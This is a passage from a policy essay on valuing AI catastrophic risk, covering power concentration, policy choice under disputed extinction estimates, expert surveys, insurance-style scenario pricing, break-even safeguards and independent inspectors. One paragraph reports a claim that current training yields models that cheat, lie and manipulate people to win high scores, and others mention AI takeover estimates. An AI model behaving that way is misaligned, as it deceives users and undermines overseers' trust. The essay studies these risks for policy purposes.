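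Accounting for concentration of power can raise or lower the estimate. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, a government or company with superhuman AI might become too powerful for elections, competitors or foreign rivals to restrain. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill other people. Both concerns add to the value of controlling the technology, but some safety measures would concentrate power further. Suppose putting all advanced AI under one national project lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 3. The project is worth having only if the dictatorship would be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. Hendrycks's proposal that the US government should eventually block utilitarian influence in AI companies has the same problem, because it would give whoever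 ran the government a say over the AI's values.

AI could also change the preferences by which people judge it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If such systems became everyone's advisers, a survey ten years later might find people content, but nobody could tell how much of that contentment the advisers had produced. Researchers studying a dam can compare the families who moved with those who stayed, but there may be no comparison group for a technology that everyone uses.

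A later willingness to pay for AI would then provide almost no evidence that building it had been right. Today's preferences are a safer basis for the decision, though people may be wrong about a technology they have never lived with. Analysts can at least record today's preferences before the change and give extra weight to policies that let people reverse their choice.

### Choosing a policy when the risk is disputed

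Estimates of the risk run from well under 1% to above 25%. Christiano and Wiblin put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can. Sen's method is to keep the whole range and see which policies that range rules out.

Suppose the extinction risk over the next decade is between 0.1% and 30% if governments do nothing new. The table compares five policies, using invented costs and effects. As before, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $34 trillion to Americans.

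| Policy | Cost, $ trillion | Share of the risk it removes | Net value at 0.1% risk, $ trillion | At 1% | At 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic rules | 0.05 | 5% | 0.12 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 51 |
| Clumsy licensing | 0.5 | 2% | −0.43 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Large safety programme | 3 | 25% | −2.2 | 5.5 | 39.5 | 252 |
| Long pause | 20 | 60% | −18.0 | 0.4 | 82 | 592 |

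The basic rules beat both doing nothing and the clumsy licensing at every risk in the range, so those two are eliminated. The basic rules are best below a risk of about 0.43%, the large programme between there and about 1.4%, and the pause above that, so all three are maximal. The values at 30% overstate what Americans could afford to pay, but correcting them with the formula behind the earlier table doesn't change the order of the options.

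Narrowing the range of risk estimates helps, as it did for the dams. If everyone agreed that the risk was at least 0.5%, the basic rules would no longer be enough, and if they agreed it was above 2%, only the pause would be. The result for the pause depends heavily on its removing 60% of the risk. If developers in other countries carried on and it removed only 5%, the large programme would be better than the pause at every risk in the table, so anyone unsure whether a pause would work should keep both options open.

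Averaging the probabilities would identify a single best option, but the result would depend mostly on the highest estimate. An analyst who thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 30% gets an average of 3.1%, which favours the pause. If the analyst halves the chance given to the high estimate, the average falls to 1.6%, close to the point where the large programme becomes the better option. A minister who saw only the average wouldn't know how much it depended on the chance given to the high estimate.

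The case for basic rules is much stronger. If the risk is 0.1%, the rules repay their cost by removing just 1.5% of that risk. People who disagree about extinction already support similar measures. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* recommends holding companies liable for what their agents do, doing more research on controlling those agents, and setting standards for how the companies run themselves. It expresses cautious optimism that control can keep up with capability. Christiano, who thinks companies should probably slow down now, also calls for transparency and shared safety standards. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics about extinction accept that companies and governments need to deal with real risks from AI.

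The range can also be too wide to be useful. If it extended down to 0.02%, doing nothing would become maximal again, because the basic rules break even only at about 0.03%. This table gives someone who is sure the risk is zero no reason to support any of the policies, though the same rules might pay for themselves by preventing ordinary accidents and hacking.

### A rough figure or an implicit zero

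Economists can accept most of these criticisms and still ask what should replace the estimates. Jones told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but was sure it was far above current spending. Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, though both papers came before the move. Leigh likewise argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis because the probabilities are uncertain would give up a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

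The reply succeeds against an analysis that leaves catastrophe out. If an agency counted what an AI rule would cost companies but gave no value for the deaths it might prevent, readers would treat the missing value as zero, as they did with the mercury limit. With even a rough value, the agency could calculate that a rule costing $1 billion would have to lower the risk by about one chance in 3.4 million to break even. People could then argue about the right question, which is whether the rule would lower the risk that much.

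Even if lives are valued at more than zero, the best amount to spend may still be zero, because the money may achieve too little. Jones's baseline is an example once all ten years of cost are counted. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that governments apply the $10 million figure inconsistently and only in some circumstances. That is a fair objection to treating the figure as proof of what voters want, but a weaker objection to using it, because an agency that values lives in car safety rules needs a reason to ignore them in AI rules.

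A rough estimate doesn't solve the problem when the missing item is a right or a question of standing, meaning whose interests count. Putting a price on consent doesn't mean that anyone has consented, and an analyst who gives future people or AI systems an arbitrary weight has made a moral choice on the public's behalf. Analysts should state such choices beside the figure so that a legislature can see and reject them.

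## Producing AI risk figures that opponents would accept

A company subject to a new AI rule may say the rule does nothing for safety, while a campaigner may say it is worth a thousand times what it costs. Porter's history suggests that neither will take the other's word, or an official's. They are more likely to accept a figure if both can check how the analyst calculated it and neither could have biased the result.

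### Surveys and forecasts as inputs

There are no past human extinctions to count, so analysts often take the probability from a survey. Jones cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which worded the question in several ways. The median answer was 5% when researchers were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when they were asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its answer should be no higher than the first. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave a chance of at least 10%.

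*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider gap, from a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, and months of discussion did little to narrow the difference.

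Suppose a rule would cost $50 billion and remove a thousandth of the risk. If each percentage point of risk is valued at $34 trillion, the rule is worth $102 billion on the experts' estimate and about $13 billion on the superforecasters'. It passes a cost-benefit test only on the experts' estimate, so an agency that chooses its panel after seeing both estimates can decide whether the rule passes.

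Track records might help decide between the panels. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, would be 32% by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

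This counts against the 0.38%, since someone who expects weak AI will probably expect little danger from it. But predicting how fast a technology improves is a different task from predicting whether it will kill everyone, and nobody can score the second prediction in time for the score to be useful. The scores also make it harder to satisfy a suspicious public, because the company leaders who did comparatively well are selling the technology.

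An agency could still make surveys harder to manipulate. It could choose the panel and the questions before anyone knows which rule the survey will affect, ask about extinction separately from loss of control, and publish the spread of answers as well as the median. It could also ask panel members to forecast events that will be settled within a year, so outsiders could check each member's accuracy on those questions.

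### Dark speculation

Two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different disasters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose describing the disaster first and estimating its probability and cost afterwards. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on past losses misses everything that hasn't happened, so they want people to keep inventing disasters and insurers to keep pricing them. The procedure has six steps:

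1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A panel of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the panel watches real events and revises its estimates.
4. The agency combines the panel's answers into an estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the account and the estimate.
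6. It writes a new account, and the process repeats from the second step.

In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city shuts the system down. The underlying model comes from insurance. With N for the number of catastrophes in a period and Z for the loss from each:

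total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If the panel expects the subway attack to cause 500 deaths, valued at $10 million each, the loss would be $5 billion. If it puts the yearly chance of such an attack between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between $500,000 and $5 million a year, whereas an estimate based only on past events would have been zero.

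The US Treasury already runs half of this procedure for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed that the government would share insurers' losses from very large attacks. Each year the Treasury writes a scenario and asks insurers what it would cost. One scenario had a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., and specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Because these details are fixed in advance, insurers can disagree only about the losses.

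*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government do for AI what it already does for terrorism, where it collects insurers' estimates of their losses from hypothetical attacks. All but the smallest insurers in the terrorism market have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, modelled losses came to more than $240 billion.

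The Treasury's exercise, though, covers what an attack would cost but not how likely one is. Opponents in the AI debate disagree most about likelihood, so the terrorism programme is weak evidence that the procedure would work for estimating likelihood, which is the harder half.

Describing a scenario in detail makes loss estimates comparable but makes probabilities confusing. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically nil, so an underwriter has to estimate the chance of something like it. If one underwriter counts any radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and another counts one in any of 50 large cities, their answers could differ fifty-fold without any real disagreement. The agency would have to define the class of events that each example represents, and keep the classes from overlapping so that no attack is counted twice.

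Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the people who write the scenarios should be independent of those who estimate them. This rule suits a suspicious audience, because a writer who wants to frighten the public can't also set the odds. The 2026 essay adds that underwriting would calm excessive fears by giving implausible disasters little weight. Underwriters have practice at this, but if an AI version worked like the terrorism exercise, in which the Treasury receives only anonymous totals, an outsider could not find out which insurers had guessed badly.

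### Working backwards from the cost of a safeguard

An agency can avoid some of the argument about the probability of an AI disaster by asking how high it would have to be for prevention to be worth the cost. In October 2025 RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US government, published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. According to RAND's publication list *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, the report examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This is break-even analysis applied to a range of accidents. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he and Frelinger based scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions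 of dollars to billions or more.

For a single incident, the analyst estimates the loss by analogy. Dividing the safeguard's yearly cost by that loss gives the smallest reduction in the incident's yearly probability that would justify the cost. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical safeguard that costs $50 million a year.

| Incident | Loss | Reduction in yearly chance needed to break even |
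|---|---|---|
| Serious software failure | $100 million | 50 percentage points |
| Subway attack, as valued above | $5 billion | 1 percentage point |
| Modelled attack on nuclear plants | $240 billion | 1 chance in 4,800 |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 chance in 68 million |

Reducing the damage from an incident can be as worthwhile as preventing it. If a $5 billion incident has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. A $50 million emergency plan that cuts the damage by a tenth would cover its cost, even if it didn't make the incident less likely.

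Evidence could settle opponents' disagreements about some rows better than others. If software failures of the first kind happen several times a year, companies and insurers will soon know whether the safeguard makes them rarer. Nobody could observe a change of one chance in 68 million. Someone who accepts the $3.4 quadrillion figure will approve almost any safeguard, while someone who thinks extinction is fantasy will approve none to prevent it. An agency that needs agreement should therefore start with the smaller incidents, and mention extinction only if those incidents don't justify the safeguard by themselves.

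Jackson gives another reason to count accidents well short of a catastrophe. They could become frequent enough to offset much of AI's value, or even make its net benefit negative. At $100 million each, 200 accidents a year would cost $20 billion. But a good record on small accidents would be little evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because extinction could result from a different kind of failure.

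### Risks that nobody has proposed to reduce

These methods matter only if officials have a reason to use them. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, Livermore (2022) argues that the main obstacle in the United States is procedural. OIRA reviews only what agencies send it, so it has no analysis to review if an agency never proposes a regulation. Courts don't correct this, because they generally won't strike down a regulation on the grounds that the agency should have worked on something more valuable.

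This would do little harm if agencies regulated everything they could, since review would then only have to stop the bad rules. Livermore calls that picture of agencies a caricature. Agencies respond to lawsuits, budgets, elections and recent news, so they tend to neglect disasters that have never happened. Livermore thinks that for catastrophic risks, including those from AI, the government is more likely to do harm by failing to act than by acting rashly.

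Livermore proposes that OIRA look for such risks itself. It would lead an interagency group, invite public comment at least once, and examine research subsidies and new laws as well as regulations. The proposal has precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" about worthwhile actions they were neglecting, and under Barack Obama it had them search their existing rules for ones to revise. Livermore says Congress would have to pay for more staff, because the office is already overstretched.

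The diagnosis is convincing, but the choice of OIRA is less so. A company or campaigner who distrusts the president would distrust a review by the president's office, particularly because OIRA would be producing the kind of figure it now checks. A body outside the White House could set the methods, as Rose-Ackerman suggests for regulation generally, while OIRA kept the job of raising neglected risks.

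A government that does propose a rule may still put a monetary figure only on its costs. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, dealt with high-risk systems, meaning those that could threaten safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost suppliers another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The Commission described the main benefits, safer products and fewer violations of rights, but gave no total for them in euros.

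The supplier's costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's price. A company can cite that figure in a press release, but someone whom faulty software has rejected for a job has no comparable figure for the harm. The Commission could have included a break-even figure. If one wrongful decision does €100,000 of harm, the rules' benefits would equal the supplier's costs if they prevented one such decision for every 7 to 11 systems. People could dispute the €100,000, but the calculation would at least include the benefits.

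### Inspectors who use their judgement

Fixed methods cover only what somebody thought to measure. Suppose a rule requires companies to spend 1,000 hours testing each model for dangerous behaviour. A company could spend all those hours on easy tests and report full compliance, and only someone who understood the testing would notice.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it has given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compares them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

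This depends on the experts' standing, as Parliament's reliance on the British actuaries did in 1853. METR's standing among AI researchers may be enough to convince them, but a rival company or a worried parent cannot repeat six people's judgement. Inspectors who share an office with the staff may also come to share their views.

The comparison with banks is also incomplete, because bank examiners work for public authorities and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that can lapse when it becomes inconvenient. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on 26 crisis games played between April 2025 and May 2026, recommends that governments build their own capacity to evaluate advanced AI instead of relying on what laboratories report about themselves.

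Inspections can combine rules with judgement. A law could fix how many inspectors each company admits, what they may see, who pays them, how long they stay and what the company may redact. Within those rules, the inspectors would be free to look where they liked and write what they thought. A competitor might accept findings it couldn't reproduce if it knew its rivals faced the same inspectors on the same terms.

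### The interests of those who make the estimates

In Platypus Economics, Wolfers presented Jones's work on AI risk and disclosed that Jones was a friend who had gone on leave to Anthropic after writing the two papers. Wolfers added that the questions need an answer wherever Jones works.

The dates matter because a later employer can't have commissioned an earlier result. A suspicious reader could still wonder whether an author had already hoped for the job, but it isn't obvious which result would please an AI company. A high value for safety supports rules that cost Anthropic money, but it may also support rules that cost its competitors more. In this case, knowing the employer was little help in finding the paper's faults. A reader finds the mismatch of units in the spending model by working through the equations.

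Donors who have long given money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI helped to pay for both procedures above. Carpenter acknowledges research support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Jackson lists the donors behind RAND's centre for advanced AI, who include Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and the arithmetic of a break-even analysis does not favour the donors. But someone who thinks they exaggerate the danger may still distrust the procedures because of who funded them.

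Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* shows how hard it is for a reader to know whom to trust on AI risk. Its writer doubted the people warning of extinction but was unsure who would be more reliable. A friend recommended a RAND report, and the writer found its proposals sensible but noted that RAND has always been close to the government and the military.

The sceptics have interests too. A company that would have to delay a product gains from a low estimate of the risk. Insurers might gain from a high one if it persuaded the government to share their losses. Most of the people who understand the subject have a stake in it, so it makes more sense to let the interested parties challenge each other's figures in public, as the electricity and railway companies did with the Army engineers. An agency could give a company and its critics the same model and require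 each to publish the inputs it would use. Readers could then see how many of the inputs the two sides disagreed about.

Investors might produce a figure that is harder to dismiss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI risks that ordinary insurance can't cover. Buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If buyers who would lose everything accept 3 percentage points of extra interest a year, they probably think the yearly chance of the disaster is no more than about 3%. A company that thinks this rate overstates the risk can buy the bonds and profit if it is right. The method fails for extinction because investors have no reason to charge more for a disaster that would leave nobody to collect the payout.

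### Whether to set standards now

Early measures can last much longer than anyone planned. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces today's accepted levels of risk for safety-critical and defence systems to the first risk analyses of the Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. No such levels exist yet for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues from the history of the internet that early choices about design and governance can have lasting effects. The report treats this as a reason to assess risks early, but it is equally a reason to worry about assessing them badly.

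*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a first attempt at putting figures on AI risk, charts the severity and persistence of 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It uses the results to separate minor deviations from bounded and strict losses of control. It uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, on scales from 0 to 100 that it calls arbitrary. That is reasonable for sorting ideas, but if a regulator copied the scale into law, a scenario in which people stayed rich but could no longer change their government might score low, and companies would soon argue over small differences in their products' scores.

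Measures of AI can also go out of date within months. A regulator who had relied on Todd's forecast might have set a score of 50% on FrontierMath as the threshold for special scrutiny, expecting no model to reach it in 2026. Similarly, the European Commission's 2021 assessment did not appraise the obligations for general-purpose models that lawmakers added later.

Experts have doubted that strict standards would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The specialists rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory standards and audits as among the least. But they answered in January and February 2025, and their ratings partly reflected what was feasible. A voluntary standard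 also does little to reassure a suspicious public, since a company can drop it when it produces an unwelcome number.

Waiting also has a drawback. Without a common method, each company will keep publishing its own figures, and nobody will be able to compare them, as happened with the river agencies before 1946. Even people who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies want better information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that reducing uncertainty should be a main aim of policy, although it warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire if AI turned out to be ordinary.

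Governments should probably standardise the reporting now and leave the thresholds open. They already know enough to standardise the wording of survey questions and the format of scenarios, and to require that funding be disclosed and ranges published. Mistakes in these rules would be easy to correct. Any number used to decide whether a company may release a model should have an expiry date, set when the number is adopted, so that nobody can accuse officials of changing it to suit a particular product. For a year after each change, agencies could publish results under both the old and new measures, so that outsiders could see how much of any improvement came from the change in method. If a measure failed as quickly as FrontierMath did, the expiry date would come too late, and somebody would have to use judgement.
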